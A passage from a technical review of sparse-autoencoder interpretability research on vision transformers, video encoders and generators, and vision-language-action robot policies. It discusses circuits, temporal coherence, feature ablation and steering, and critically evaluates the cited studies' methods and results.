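| SAE features, corrected gradients | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

Gradients in vision transformers are noisy, so the correction removes or rescales some of the backward paths. It made a large difference, especially for CLIP, which suggests that attribution patching with ordinary gradients often identifies the wrong features in these models.

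Each circuit belongs to one image and one class, so the faithfulness figures don't mean that a circuit reproduces 94% of the model's answers, and they aren't comparable with the transcoders' accuracies. The method searches for features that raise the class's score. Features that lower it can be left out of the circuit, and the median then replaces their values. As a result, a circuit may score higher than the full model, and Kim and colleagues count any such value as 100%. The circuits can also contain nodes for the SAE's reconstruction error, which nobody can interpret.

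In a more direct test, removing a feature lowered the activity of later features in its circuit by 54–55% on average, compared with 31–36% in random circuits. So the links reflect real effects, although the gap from random circuits is smaller than it was for faithfulness.

The circuits also helped find misleading cues. One for the class "freight car" contained features for wheels, containers and graffiti, which often appears on freight cars in ImageNet. Kim and colleagues removed one misleading feature for each of seven classes. The model's score for distinguishing images of the real class from images with only the misleading cue rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 0.5 is chance, while its overall accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. SpuFix, an existing method that analyses all the training images of a class, reached 0.917.

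Circuits of this kind leave out how attention moves information between patches. Kim and colleagues average each feature over all tokens, which makes a circuit small enough to read but hides where in the image each step happens. The circuits also depend on the particular SAEs used. Matched features from different training runs can have different effects, so a second set of SAEs might well produce a different circuit for the same image of an apple. Building circuits from several runs would show which links recur.

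## Features in video models

Some concepts in video exist only in the order of the frames. For example, an opening door and a closing door can pass through exactly the same positions, so a single frame may not show which is happening. Other concepts, such as a hand or a plate, are visible in each frame, and their features should stay active as long as the object is in view. An SAE for video should capture both kinds, but changes that help it capture one kind can make it worse at capturing the other.

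Whether a feature can represent motion depends partly on the encoder. DINOv2 can process a clip frame by frame, but then no token contains information from another frame. A feature could represent a half-open door but not a door in the act of opening, although a later classifier could still compare frames. Video encoders such as VideoMAE divide the clip into small blocks of space and time and apply attention across them, so a single token can represent movement. VideoMAE learns by reconstructing the pixels of hidden blocks, while V-JEPA learns by predicting their representations. *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024) reports that V-JEPA did particularly well on tasks that require understanding fine-grained motion, where large image models did worse.

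### Features that flicker

In *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Dokme and Vishwanath (2026) trained SAEs on DINOv2 and VideoMAE. Most results come from 10,000 clips of Something-Something v2 (SSv2), which shows hands handling objects and has 174 action labels, such as "pushing something from left to right". They also used Kinetics-400, which has 400 kinds of action and more camera movement. Each SAE had 6,144 features, with 64 active per token.

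Dokme and Vishwanath measured temporal coherence as the correlation between a feature's strength in one frame and its strength in the next. It averaged 0.435 for DINOv2's original activations and 0.277 for a standard TopK SAE, a drop of 36%. They attribute the drop to the TopK rule. If two features have nearly equal scores at the cut-off, a tiny change in the image can change which one is kept, so a feature for a pushing hand may vanish for a frame and then return.

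This explanation is plausible, but the SAE may also be weak. It explained only 45% of the variance in DINOv2's activations, whereas Fel and colleagues explained over 88% with eight active features and a larger dictionary.

### Rewarding stable codes

To reduce the flicker, Dokme and Vishwanath add a contrastive loss, adapted from an SAE for text. For a patch in one frame, it is

−log( exp(s⁺/τ) / Σ exp(s/τ) )

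where s⁺ is the cosine similarity between the patch's feature strengths and those at the same position in the next frame. The sum runs over s⁺ and the similarities to other patches, and τ sets how sharply the loss separates them. There are three versions:

- Temporal compares the same position in consecutive frames.
- Separate adds a second loss for horizontal neighbours within a frame.
- Raster reads the patches row by row, then frame by frame, and compares each with the next in that sequence.

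Temporal and Separate also have nested (Matryoshka) versions, in which the first 20% of the features must reconstruct the activation on their own. The table gives results for DINOv2 on SSv2. Accuracy (in percent) is for a linear classifier that predicts the action.

| Input to the classifier | Accuracy | Coherence | Variance explained | Monosemanticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 17.4 | 0.435 | – | – |
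| Standard SAE | 19.1 | 0.277 | 0.454 | 0.359 |
| Temporal | 20.2 | 0.299 | 0.320 | 0.337 |
| Temporal, nested | 20.4 | 0.360 | 0.334 | 0.334 |
| Temporal, nested, tuned for coherence | 20.0 | 0.462 | 0.281 | 0.344 |
| Separate | 20.2 | 0.290 | 0.318 | 0.333 |
| Separate, nested | 19.7 | 0.358 | 0.310 | 0.326 |
| Raster | 18.3 | 0.306 | 0.418 | 0.375 |

Every version reconstructs worse than the standard SAE. Raster's reconstruction suffers least, and it has the highest monosemanticity score, but it is less accurate than the standard SAE. The others gain at most about a point of accuracy and lose a little monosemanticity. Only the version tuned for coherence is more coherent than DINOv2, and it has the worst reconstruction in the table. Exceeding DINOv2's coherence is not obviously desirable, because the SAE's output then changes less over time than the representation it is supposed to describe.

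Such a loss can erase features that show a change of action. Suppose a video encoder's patch on a door has three features, for "door", "opening" and "closing". When the door starts to close, their strengths go from (1, 2, 0) to (1, 0, 2). The cosine similarity is 0.2, and with τ = 0.1 and one other patch at a similarity of 0.5, the loss is about 3.05. If the SAE drops both action features, the strengths are (1, 0, 0) in both frames and the loss falls to 0.007, but the features no longer show when the action changed. The reconstruction loss penalizes dropping them, so the result depends on the weight of the contrastive loss.

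Earlier work on learning from video ran into the same problem. *Unsupervised Feature Learning from Temporal Data* (2015) notes that features trained to vary slowly are by definition invariant to changes over time. In *Unsupervised Learning of Spatiotemporally Coherent Metrics* (2014), the features with by far the best temporal coherence did significantly worse than others at an image-recognition task.

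Dokme and Vishwanath didn't directly test whether their SAEs lose such moments. With the temporal loss, accuracy mostly rose at DINOv2's last layer but fell from 11.3% to 2.4% at layer 7, so the loss can destroy useful information.

### The gains in classification and retrieval

Separate with a high contrastive weight gave the largest gain in action classification, reaching 21.3%, which is 3.9 percentage points above the original activations. The standard SAE alone gained 1.7 points. Some of the remaining 2.2 points are probably luck, because this setting was the best of 29.

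The accuracy is weak evidence about whether the features capture the order of events. The classifier appears to receive one number per feature for the whole clip, pooled over frames. If so, a clip played backwards would give the same numbers for DINOv2, and the classifier could distinguish pushing left from pushing right only by incidental differences between the clips.

Dokme and Vishwanath also matched clips to written action labels by learning a linear map from the features to CLIP's text vectors. The table shows how often the top-ranked result was correct.

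| Input | DINOv2 | VideoMAE |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 4.6% | 13.4% |
| SAE reconstruction | 5.4% | 15.2% |
| Standard SAE features | 13.0% | 25.6% |
| Best contrastive SAE features | 13.1% | 25.1% |

The 2.8-fold gain on DINOv2 therefore comes almost entirely from the standard SAE, and the contrastive loss adds 0.1 points. Dokme and Vishwanath argue that the gain is not merely due to more numbers per clip (6,144 instead of 768), because the reconstruction, which has 768, also beats the original. But the reconstruction keeps only 0.8 points of the 8.4-point gain, so most of the gain seems to depend on the larger number of inputs.

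Action accuracy may not depend on learned decoder directions. An SAE with its decoder frozen at random directions and only its encoder trained reached 19.6% action accuracy, compared with 19.7% for a fully trained SAE. Reconstruction was worse, however, with variance explained on whole clips falling from 0.91 to 0.58.

On Kinetics-400, DINOv2's original activations reached 33.3%, the standard SAE 28.3% and the temporal SAE 30.5%. Dokme and Vishwanath suspect that camera movement is the cause, because the temporal loss assumes that a position shows the same thing in consecutive frames. This could explain why the temporal loss helped less on this dataset, but not why the standard SAE scored five points below the original activations, since it doesn't compare frames.

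The features also show little sign of representing actions. Among the eight clips that activated a feature most strongly, the most common action label appeared on an average of 1.36 clips for the standard SAE and 1.74 for Raster. For eight random clips, the average would be about 1.2 if all 174 labels were equally common. The features may well represent objects and scenes instead.

### Finding features that depend on motion

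A feature that is active whenever a ball rolls left may respond to the motion, or only to the ball's position at that moment. *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test* (Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich, 2026) separates the two with 3,000 synthetic clips of a white ball on a grey background. The ball starts at a random position, possibly off-screen, so in every frame it is equally likely to be anywhere in view. A feature that depends only on position then has the same average strength in frame 2 as in frame 14, and its average covariance with speed, or with any other property of the motion, must be zero. If the measured covariance clearly differs from zero, the feature depends on more than the ball's current position.

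In the last layer, the test flagged 172 of 6,144 SAE features in VideoMAE, 62 of 8,192 in V-JEPA 2 and 13 of 6,144 in TimeSformer, another video transformer. It flagged none in DINOv2, as it should. Most SAE features never responded to the ball, so these counts don't show how common motion features are. A flagged feature might track only a frame's position in the clip, if the motion changes systematically over the course of the clips. The DINOv2 result can't rule out this error because DINOv2 receives no frame numbers.

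Li and colleagues then removed the directions of the flagged features from the encoders and measured accuracy on SSv2. For comparison, they removed the same number of features that showed no sign of depending on motion, and the same number of randomly chosen unflagged features.

| Encoder | Nothing removed | Motion features | Static features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMAE, fine-tuned on SSv2 | 62.9% | 57.2% | 60.2% | 60.2% |
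| V-JEPA 2 | 68.1% | 57.8% | 54.0% | 56.2% |
| TimeSformer | 49.5% | 46.0% | 45.5% | 49.0% |

VideoMAE was the only model in which removing motion features did the most damage. These encoders contain features that depend on several frames, but this experiment gives no general reason to think those features matter more than others for recognising actions.

### Motion in predictive video models

The last layer may be the wrong place to look for motion features. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers, rather than SAEs, on every layer of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2. In V-JEPA 2, the classifiers' accuracy at telling physically possible clips from impossible ones, such as those in which an object vanishes, jumped from near chance to about 85–95% a third of the way through the network, then declined towards the output. The direction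 of motion became readable at the same depth, while speed was readable from the first layers. Accuracy on SSv2 did not jump in this way, so SSv2 may also be a poor test of motion features.

Direction was spread over about 40 to 50 dimensions, with individual units tuned to different directions around a circle. An SAE might cover such a circle with many features, as in the example of hues, so editing one feature would do little. The steering results fit this. Changing the activation along one direction left an average error of over 80 degrees from the target, close to the 90 degrees expected from random guessing. Changing it along all the identified directions reduced the error to under half a degree. However, these errors were measured by a classifier reading the edited activation, not from V-JEPA 2's subsequent predictions.

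Attention to nearby patches and frames seems to produce this information about direction. When Joseph, Garrido and colleagues suppressed that attention in the layers around the jump, the share of variance in direction that a classifier could explain fell from 0.97 to 0.14, while ImageNet accuracy fell only from 33.7% to 33.1%.

V-JEPA 2 is hard to interpret because it has no decoder that turns its representations into pixels, according to *Probing the Latent World* (2026). Another approach is to build sparsity into the predictive model itself, as in *LpWM* (2026), which predicts the results of actions. In one test environment with several regimes of motion, the set of active units indicated which regime applied, with 94–99% accuracy.

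### Video generators

*EraseSAE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an SAE to remove unwanted content from two text-to-video diffusion models, CogVideoX-5B and HunyuanVideo. The SAE replaces the usual matrices with small filters that slide over each frame, and it has separate features for the background and for each target concept. Unlike an ordinary SAE, it is trained with a kind of label. The generator's attention to the concept's name marks where the concept appears, and training penalises the concept's features for being active elsewhere.

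For five celebrities, an average of 76% of a concept feature's activity occurred on the correct person, compared with 37% for a linear SAE. Equal activity on all five would give 20%. The training penalty directly rewards this concentration, which makes the higher figure less surprising.

Subtracting the features was a poor way to remove a concept. On HunyuanVideo, it only reduced the share of videos in which a detector found nudity from 68.1% to 51.3%. The final method uses the features as a mask and steers generation towards a safe prompt within the masked region, which lowered the rate to 7.1%. The SAE is useful here for locating the concept. Comparing its masks with ones taken directly from the generator's attention maps would show how much the SAE adds.

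These targets all concern appearance. For motion, *Motion Concept Unlearning in Video Diffusion Models* (2026) examines the generator's attention to the text and its encoding of time, and uses the findings to develop a method for erasing movements. *Motion Attribution for Video Generation* (2026) traces movements back to the training clips that influenced them, which can guide data selection but doesn't identify internal features.

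### Attribution over space and time

An ordinary saliency map for video combines where the evidence is with when it occurs. Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026), in *Disentangling Where and When*, learn a separate mask for each. The spatial mask blurs unimportant regions. The temporal mask replaces unimportant frames with copies of the nearest important one, which freezes the movement but leaves the objects visible. For a clip labelled "put down plate", the spatial mask should preserve the evidence for the noun "plate", and the temporal mask should preserve the evidence for the verb "put down".

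On two kitchen datasets and SSv2, removing what the masks marked as important generally lowered the classifier's confidence faster than removing what existing methods marked. The masks were also about five times smaller on the kitchen clips. They separate noun from verb imperfectly, since the noun and verb scores each influenced both masks to a similar degree during optimisation. SSv2's labels don't split into noun and verb, so the second mask is trained there to favour frames with visible movement, and its agreement with motion is partly a result of that training.

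*READ* (2026) also scores time and space separately, for the VideoMamba network. READ identified the relevant frames better than the methods it was compared with, and was competitive at identifying the relevant regions. Neither method shows which internal features the classifier used in those frames.

### Tools and missing tests

*Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source toolkit that supports over 75 image and video transformers, including the video models ViViT, trained on labelled clips, and V-JEPA. Users can record and edit the models' activations and train SAEs or transcoders on them. The paper lists more than 80 trained SAEs and transcoders, but these are for the image encoders CLIP and DINO, so anyone studying V-JEPA has to train their own.

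Several tests that researchers have applied to image features are missing from these SAE studies of video encoders:

- **Human concepts:** Nobody measured precision and recall against labelled objects or actions. *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery* (2024), which finds concepts without an SAE, did compare them with labelled object tracks, and the same test would suit SAE features.
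- **Controlled edits of real clips:** The moving ball is a controlled test, but nobody changed one object or reversed one action in a natural clip to see whether the matching features responded.
- **Repeated training:** Dokme and Vishwanath trained with three seeds and found nearly identical overall scores. They didn't match individual features between runs or compare the effects of removing them.
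- **Random baselines:** The frozen decoder covers reconstruction and action accuracy, but not coherence or monosemanticity.
- **Circuits:** Nobody traced how features in one layer of a video encoder produce features in the next.

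## Sparse features in robot policies

Features are harder to label in a robot policy than in a language model, where a researcher can check which words a feature makes more likely. A robot policy outputs numbers for the position, rotation and gripper of an arm, and no vocabulary connects these numbers to concepts. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* that the effects of editing a feature are also harder to judge. A single altered command may be noise, and a recognisable outcome, such as a missed cup, appears only after many further commands, so each test of an edit requires a set of complete rollouts.

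Small errors also accumulate. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026) uses LIBERO data in which an episode lasts about 160 time steps on average. The policy processed new camera images every five steps, so it made about 32 decisions per attempt. If an SAE's reconstruction had only a 1% chance of causing a fatal mistake at each decision, the robot would complete about 72% of its attempts (0.99³²).

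### Does the robot still work with an SAE in place?

Jin and colleagues trained BatchTopK SAEs on OpenVLA and π0.5, with 64 active features per token, then replaced the activations with the SAE reconstructions, one layer at a time. At layer 16 of OpenVLA, the SAE explained 99.9% of the variance, yet the success rate fell from 68.0% to zero. At the last layer, it fell to 34.8%. With π0.5, the robot still succeeded in over 95% of attempts at every layer they tested.

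The likely reason is how the two policies produce commands. OpenVLA picks each of the seven numbers in a command from 256 bins, one after another. A small error in an activation can change which bin it picks, and a wrong number affects the ones that follow. π0.5 outputs continuous values, so such an error tends to cause only a small error in the movement. OpenVLA's failed rollouts typically ended with the arm almost still. The camera image then stopped changing, so the policy kept repeating the same tiny commands.

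Grant and colleagues found the same problem in OpenVLA, where an SAE at any layer but the last made every attempt fail. OpenVLA-OFT, which is the same size but has continuous outputs, still succeeded in 80.1% of attempts on average with an SAE, compared with 95.4% without one.

### Why averaging over action tokens fails

The action expert in π0.5 plans 50 commands at once and keeps a separate token for each. Grant and colleagues compared two ways of applying an SAE to these tokens. A per-token SAE reconstructs each token separately. A mean-pooled SAE reconstructs the average of the 50 tokens and writes the same result back to all of them. π0.5 succeeded in 89.9% of attempts without an SAE, 81.3% with per-token SAEs, and 3.3% with mean-pooled SAEs, even though the mean-pooled SAEs explained over 95% of the variance.

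A small example shows how both figures can be true. Suppose three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 6, for approaching a bowl, gripping it and lifting it. Their average is 3. A mean-pooled SAE is trained to reconstruct that average, so it gets a perfect score if it outputs 3. But the policy then receives 3 for every token, and its input no longer distinguishes the approach from the lift. Variance explained doesn't measure this loss, because averaging removed the differences between tokens before the SAE received its input.

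Grant and colleagues repeated the comparison on four other policies. Like π0.5, X-VLA and GR00T N1.5 are VLAs that generate continuous actions step by step from noise. The last column of the table shows results for a per-token SAE with a temporal contrastive loss, like the one Dokme and Vishwanath used on video. All figures are success rates in percent, averaged over layers and LIBERO suites.

| Policy | No SAE | Per-token | Mean-pooled | With temporal loss |
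|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 89.9 | 81.3 | 3.3 | 71.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4 | 80.1 | 7.3 | 46.2 |
| X-VLA | 95.2 | 50.6 | 80.4 | 23.5 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9 | 80.0 | 82.6 | 76.2 |
| SmolVLA | 67.3 | 67.2 | 66.4 | 35.1 |

Grant and colleagues conclude that the right choice depends on the architecture. They think the action tokens of X-VLA, GR00T and SmolVLA are nearly the same at every position, so averaging loses little. This may well be true of X-VLA and GR00T, but the SmolVLA result is hard to compare with the others. For technical reasons, Grant and colleagues applied SmolVLA's SAEs only to the output of each MLP, while in the other policies the SAE replaced the whole residual stream. So the rest of SmolVLA's residual stream kept the differences between tokens whatever the SAE did.

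Reconstruction also predicted behaviour poorly in the per-token results. The per-token SAEs explained about 99% of the variance in X-VLA and 98% in π0.5, but they lowered X-VLA's success rate by 45 percentage points and π0.5's by only 9. Allowing more active features can help. In a separate test at two layers of π0.5's expert, per-token SAEs gave a success rate of 45% with 32 active features and 85% with 128, which is almost the same as without an SAE. The success rate with mean-pooled SAEs stayed below 14% in every combination of layer, suite and sparsity.

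The temporal loss lowered the success rate of every policy, probably because it erased moment-to-moment differences that the policies need. In π0.5, it raised the average cosine similarity between consecutive codes from 0.86 to 0.997 while the variance explained stayed above 97%. Grant and colleagues tried only one weight for this loss, so a smaller weight might do less damage.

### Writing the reconstruction back as a residual

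In three of the policies, the robot recovered when Grant and colleagues added the SAE's change to the activations instead of replacing them with the mean-pooled reconstruction. Success rose from 0% to 73.3% in OpenVLA-OFT, from 2.0% to 82.0% in GR00T and from 3.3% to 100% in X-VLA. They have no such result for π0.5.

In the example above, suppose the SAE reconstructs the average of 3 as 2.9. Adding that change of −0.1 to each token gives 0.9, 1.9 and 5.9, which preserves the differences between them. The recovery therefore supports the explanation that the robot needs these differences. It is weak evidence that mean-pooled features describe the policy well, because the differences never pass through the SAE.

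Each of the three recoveries also comes from a single test setting. With ordinary replacement, mean-pooled SAEs averaged 80.4% on X-VLA and 82.6% on GR00T, so the settings where they scored 3.3% and 2.0% can't be typical of these policies.

Averaging had a different effect in PaliGemma, the vision-language model inside π0.5. Mean-pooled SAEs reduced success to zero at layers 0 to 12 but left it at 60–85% at layers 14 to 17. Grant and colleagues suggest that the late layers hold a goal that is the same at every position. Another explanation is that edits to late layers have less effect. Jin and colleagues note that the action expert reads PaliGemma layer by layer, so an edit reaches only the layers after it, and an edit to the output of layer 17 reaches none.

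### General and memorised features

Swann and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on OpenVLA and on two versions of π0.5, one fine-tuned on LIBERO and the other on DROID, a set of real-robot demonstrations with 1,545 tasks. To interpret a feature, they plotted its strength over an episode next to the camera images, looked for events that coincided with its peaks, and checked the episodes in which it was strongest. They judged 95 of 120 randomly chosen features interpretable.

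Interpretable features are not necessarily useful beyond the training data. Swann and colleagues call a feature general if it responds to the same kind of event in many scenes, and memorised if it responds to a particular episode, scene or narrow version of a task. Some of the general features in π0.5 are:

- **Grasp and place (F1129):** active when the gripper takes hold of an object and when it puts the object down. It switches on twice in tasks with one object and four times in tasks with two.
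- **Transport (F1902):** active while the arm carries an object, and stronger as the arm approaches the goal.
- **Alignment before a grasp (F128):** active when the gripper is directly above the object it will pick up.
- **Pinch grasp (F586, from DROID):** active when the gripper holds something thin, such as the edge of a plate, and about half as strong when it holds a can.

To classify thousands of features, Swann and colleagues compute four statistics for each. Coverage c is the share of episodes in which the feature is active at all. The other three are averages over those episodes: the onset count o is how often the feature switches on, a is its peak strength, and r is the typical length of one period of activity as a share of the episode. A logistic regression turns them into a probability that the feature is general, P = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). For LIBERO and DROID, the scores are

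s(LIBERO) = −4.20 + 1.89o + 1.80c + 0.52a − 0.36r

s(DROID) = −1.78 + 0.74o + 2.36c + 0.35a − 1.04r

Features count as general if they switch on often and in many episodes, and as memorised if they stay active for long periods. By this measure, most features are memorised. In the LIBERO version of π0.5, 2.6% of the PaliGemma features were general, compared with 10.8% in the DROID version. In OpenVLA, fine-tuned on a single LIBERO suite, 0.4% of features were general. Swann and colleagues conclude that larger and more varied fine-tuning datasets produce more general features.

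The formulas give some reason to doubt these figures. The table applies them to four invented features, all with a peak strength of 0.5.

| Invented feature | c | o | r | P, LIBERO | P, DROID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp and release, in every episode | 1.00 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Final placement, in every episode | 1.00 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| A wine bottle, in a tenth of episodes | 0.10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
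| One particular kitchen, nearly throughout | 0.02 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

The wine-bottle feature could recognise bottles in any scene and still count as memorised because bottles are rare in the data. Swann and colleagues acknowledge that a dataset's make-up can cause such errors. The final-placement feature has identical statistics in both columns, yet it counts as memorised under the LIBERO formula and general under the DROID formula. Some of the rise from 2.6% to 10.8% may therefore come from using different formulas. Applying one formula to both versions would help separate this effect from a real difference between the policies.

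The researchers also fitted the regression to only 30 hand-labelled features, after excluding ambiguous ones. They labelled these features using some of the same statistics that the regression uses, and its 97–100% accuracy on them is partly due to this overlap.

Swann and colleagues also tracked π0.5 during fine-tuning on DROID. Coverage fell and periods of activity became longer, which they interpret as a loss of generality. Knowledge insulation, a training method that protects the vision-language model from changes during fine-tuning, seemed to reverse both trends. But the classifier's output changed little. The median probability of being general was 0.190 after 10,000 steps, 0.181 after 90,000 and 0.206 with knowledge insulation. Swann and colleagues call this weak support for using such statistics to monitor training.

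Other researchers have already adopted these four statistics. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) combines them with three others to classify SAE features, and uses the results to compare VLAs with robot policies that also predict future observations. Researchers need to test such a classifier on rare but real concepts, such as the wine bottle, before they can treat "memorised" as a finding about the policy rather than the dataset.

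### Steering general features

Swann and colleagues tested two of the general features on three tasks each. They added each feature's direction to every token at layer 5 of PaliGemma, from the tenth time step until the end of the episode. With the alignment feature, the arm moved above the correct object and hovered there without picking it up. With the transport feature, the arm skipped the grasp and went straight to the goal, and in one task it pushed the basket out of the way.

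These behaviours fit the labels and are probably too specific to come from a random disturbance. However, both edits make the robot fail at its task, and a few trajectories don't show how reliably the edits work. The transport feature may represent "carry the object to its goal", or it may trigger a movement to wherever the goal stood during training. Grant and colleagues argue that steering one feature can't separate an object from its usual location, because the two vary together in the training data. Moving the basket before steering would directly test which explanation is right.

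Grant and colleagues also report that Swann and colleagues used SAE features on a physical robot to steer which object π0.5 chose when its instruction was empty.

The SAE may not have to be trained on a robot policy. In *Controlling Vision–Language–Action Policies through Sparse Latent Directions* (2025), Khan, Boskov and colleagues used an SAE trained on text to steer the gripper of Magma, a VLA, in simulation. They compared pairs of inputs that differ in the target action and derived a steering direction from the SAE features that changed. This suggests that some directions learned from text remain usable after a language model becomes part of a robot policy. As Swann and colleagues point out, though, the method can change many features at once, and Khan and colleagues don't analyse whether those features are interpretable. The difference between the two inputs' original activations might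 steer the gripper just as well without an SAE.

### Features tied to events

Swann and colleagues start from features and then look for matching events in the videos. Jin and colleagues work in the opposite direction. They first find important moments in the robot's movement, without using the SAE, and then search for features that change at those moments. Their method has four steps:

1. Reduce the path of the gripper to a few key points, choosing the smallest set for which straight lines between the points stay close to the real path. A rollout usually has four to seven.
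2. Group similar key points from different rollouts of the same task, using the camera images, the state of the arm and how far the rollout has progressed. Drop any group that appears in less than half of the rollouts.
3. Score every feature by how sharply its strength changes within five time steps of these events.
4. Set the highest-scoring features to zero, one at a time, and measure the success rate.

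The score in step 3 compares a feature's activity with three shapes: a brief pulse, a step up and a step down. It ignores the feature's average level. For example, a feature that jumps from 0 to 1 at the moment of the grasp scores about 1.65 against the step-up shape, while a feature that stays at 4 throughout scores zero. Ranking features by average strength would reverse their order.

Jin and colleagues compared this ranking with one based on average strength over the whole task and with a random choice of features. The table gives success rates in percent, shown as a range where they tested four layers.

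| Part of the policy | No edit | Event ranking | Average strength | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0 | 48.8 | 63.5 | 68.7 |
| π0.5, PaliGemma | 96.7–96.8 | 94.2–96.0 | 94.0–96.7 | 95.8–96.3 |
| π0.5, action expert | 96.4 | 0.0–15.2 | 0.0–0.2 | 73.0–95.7 |

The OpenVLA result is good evidence that timing helps to find features that matter. Removing the features that changed at events did more damage than removing those with the highest average strength, even though removing a stronger feature changes the activation more. The two rankings shared only 5% of their top features.

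In the action expert, both rankings picked features whose removal almost always stopped the robot. This could be because these features are strong, so removing them is a large edit. Jin and colleagues take it as a sign that the expert is sensitive to many changes, not that the chosen features have specific roles in events. In both OpenVLA and the expert, removing features chosen on one task also caused nearly the same drop in performance on another task, so the features are probably part of manipulation in general.

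The PaliGemma results may be compatible with those of Swann and colleagues, who found that single features at layer 5 could change the robot's behaviour completely. Forcing the alignment feature to a high value on every token may be enough to make the arm hover, even if the feature isn't necessary for a normal grasp. Information in PaliGemma also seems to be spread over several features. When Jin and colleagues removed 16 random active features together at layer 0, success on LIBERO-Goal fell from 97.8% to 8.0%. At layer 16, the same edit had almost no effect on any suite.

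### Adjusting a movement without stopping it

Jin and colleagues also measured how high π0.5 lifted a bowl in two tasks, because a success rate can't show whether an edit changed how the robot performed a task. Multiplying one feature in the action expert by 1.5 raised the lift by 6.1 cm in one task, and another feature raised it by 7.2 cm in the other. The robot completed the task in all 50 of these attempts.

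This kind of control is more useful than making the robot fail, but the test was small. Jin and colleagues screened six features for each task and highlighted the best. One of the two successful features came from the random sample, so the ranking wasn't needed to find it. They also found that when they edited the expert, success could change abruptly within a narrow range of edit strengths. Setting the strength slightly too far from its normal value may therefore make the arm unstable instead of slightly changing its movement.

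Jin and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 to move a physical robot arm towards either red or yellow chips, and scaled features in the model's action expert. Stronger suppression at layer 17 left the arm farther from the chips named in the instruction, while the effects at earlier layers were noisier. The features therefore affect behaviour outside simulation, but this experiment shows only that suppressing them can make the arm follow its instruction less well. Jin and colleagues leave reliable control over which colour the arm approaches, and safe limits on the strength of edits, to future work.

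### Removing one feature at a time

Grant and colleagues tested single features in five policies. They looked for features that were stronger in tasks with a particular concept, such as "open" or "bowl", and weighted the difference by how often each feature was active. They then removed these features one at a time. The share of concept–task combinations in which this had no effect varied widely:

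- OpenVLA-OFT: 92%
- X-VLA: 82%
- GR00T N1.5: 59%
- π0.5: 54%
- SmolVLA: 28%

Grant and colleagues suggest that a concept is spread over several features, so the others can compensate when one is removed. This is plausible, but removing some of the features may have had no effect because they were inactive during the task. For example, a feature for "open" may well be inactive while the robot puts soup in a basket. Counting only the combinations in which the feature was active would show how much redundancy there is.

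SmolVLA's low figure is not good evidence that its features matter more. Every feature removal in its action expert changed performance on LIBERO-Object, but the average change was only −3.9 percentage points. Differences this small may be mostly ordinary variation between rollouts.

At most layers of the action-generating parts of π0.5 and GR00T, at least 40% of the removals lowered success by 50 points or more. In the other three policies, fewer than 10% did at almost every layer. The π0.5 result agrees with Jin and colleagues' finding that its expert is fragile. In GR00T, removing features only early in the episode lowered success by 29.7 points, almost as much as removing them throughout (30.5), compared with about 14 points in the middle or at the end. Part of this difference may arise because early mistakes accumulate.

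How researchers choose a feature can matter more than whether it has a clear label. In π0.5, the best feature for each of three concepts, such as "open", perfectly separated the LIBERO tasks that involve the concept from those that don't. But there are only ten tasks, and just two involve opening something, so a feature that detected those two scenes would do equally well. On LIBERO-Object, removing features that matched concepts left success at 93%, while removing a feature chosen because it tracked the motor commands lowered success by 14 points.

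The dictionaries may not transfer between environments either. At layer 0 of X-VLA, an SAE trained on LIBERO explained 99% of the activation variance on LIBERO but only 34% on WidowX, a different simulated robot. By the middle layers, SAEs trained on LIBERO did no better on WidowX than always predicting the average activation.

### Dictionaries no wider than the activation

Swann and colleagues gave each SAE only as many features as the activation has dimensions, for example 2,048 at each PaliGemma layer, although superposition is the usual reason for using larger dictionaries. They found that larger dictionaries had far more dead features and were about as easy to interpret. Jin and colleagues also matched the number of features to the activation's dimensions for π0.5 in simulation.

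If π0.5 stores more features than dimensions, dictionaries of this size can't give each feature its own direction, and some atoms will probably mix several features. This could explain why Swann and colleagues still see signs of superposition when they steer. Grant and colleagues used dictionaries four or eight times as wide as the activation, so the studies' claims about single features are not directly comparable.

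### Simpler ways to steer a robot

An SAE takes a lot of data and computation to train, so it should be compared with methods that find directions with less of both. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Häon, Stocking and colleagues use directions the policy already contains. Each neuron in an MLP, also called a feed-forward network, adds a fixed direction to the residual stream. The researchers compare these directions with the language model's word vectors, group those related to words such as "faster" or "higher", and set the corresponding neurons to a chosen value. According to Grant and colleagues, this changed the speed and lift height of OpenVLA and π0-FAST, a relative of π0.5. Häon and colleagues also tested the method on a physical arm.

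The neurons already have word labels, so the features don't need naming. Swann and colleagues object that each direction may still mix several concepts, so the method may not extend to more abstract ones. This concern is reasonable, but it rests on an argument about superposition rather than a measurement of how well either method steers.

Jin and colleagues tried the method on their robot with the chips. They selected six directions for red and six for yellow, and told the robot only to "approach the chips". Over ten rollouts per condition, the directions didn't reliably draw the arm to the matching colour, and the results overlapped with those for random vectors. Naming the colour in the instruction worked better. This is weak evidence against the method in general, since they used only one strength and tested colours, while Häon and colleagues had success with speed and height. The result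 doesn't favour SAEs either, because Jin and colleagues' own SAE features didn't reliably control which colour the arm approached.

Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) use linear observers and controllers in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*. An observer is a linear function trained to read a property, such as the height of the gripper, from the activation h. The controller then makes the smallest change to h that gives the property a desired value. If the observer computes w · h + b and the target is y, the smallest change in the simplest case is

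δ = (y − w · h − b) w / ‖w‖²

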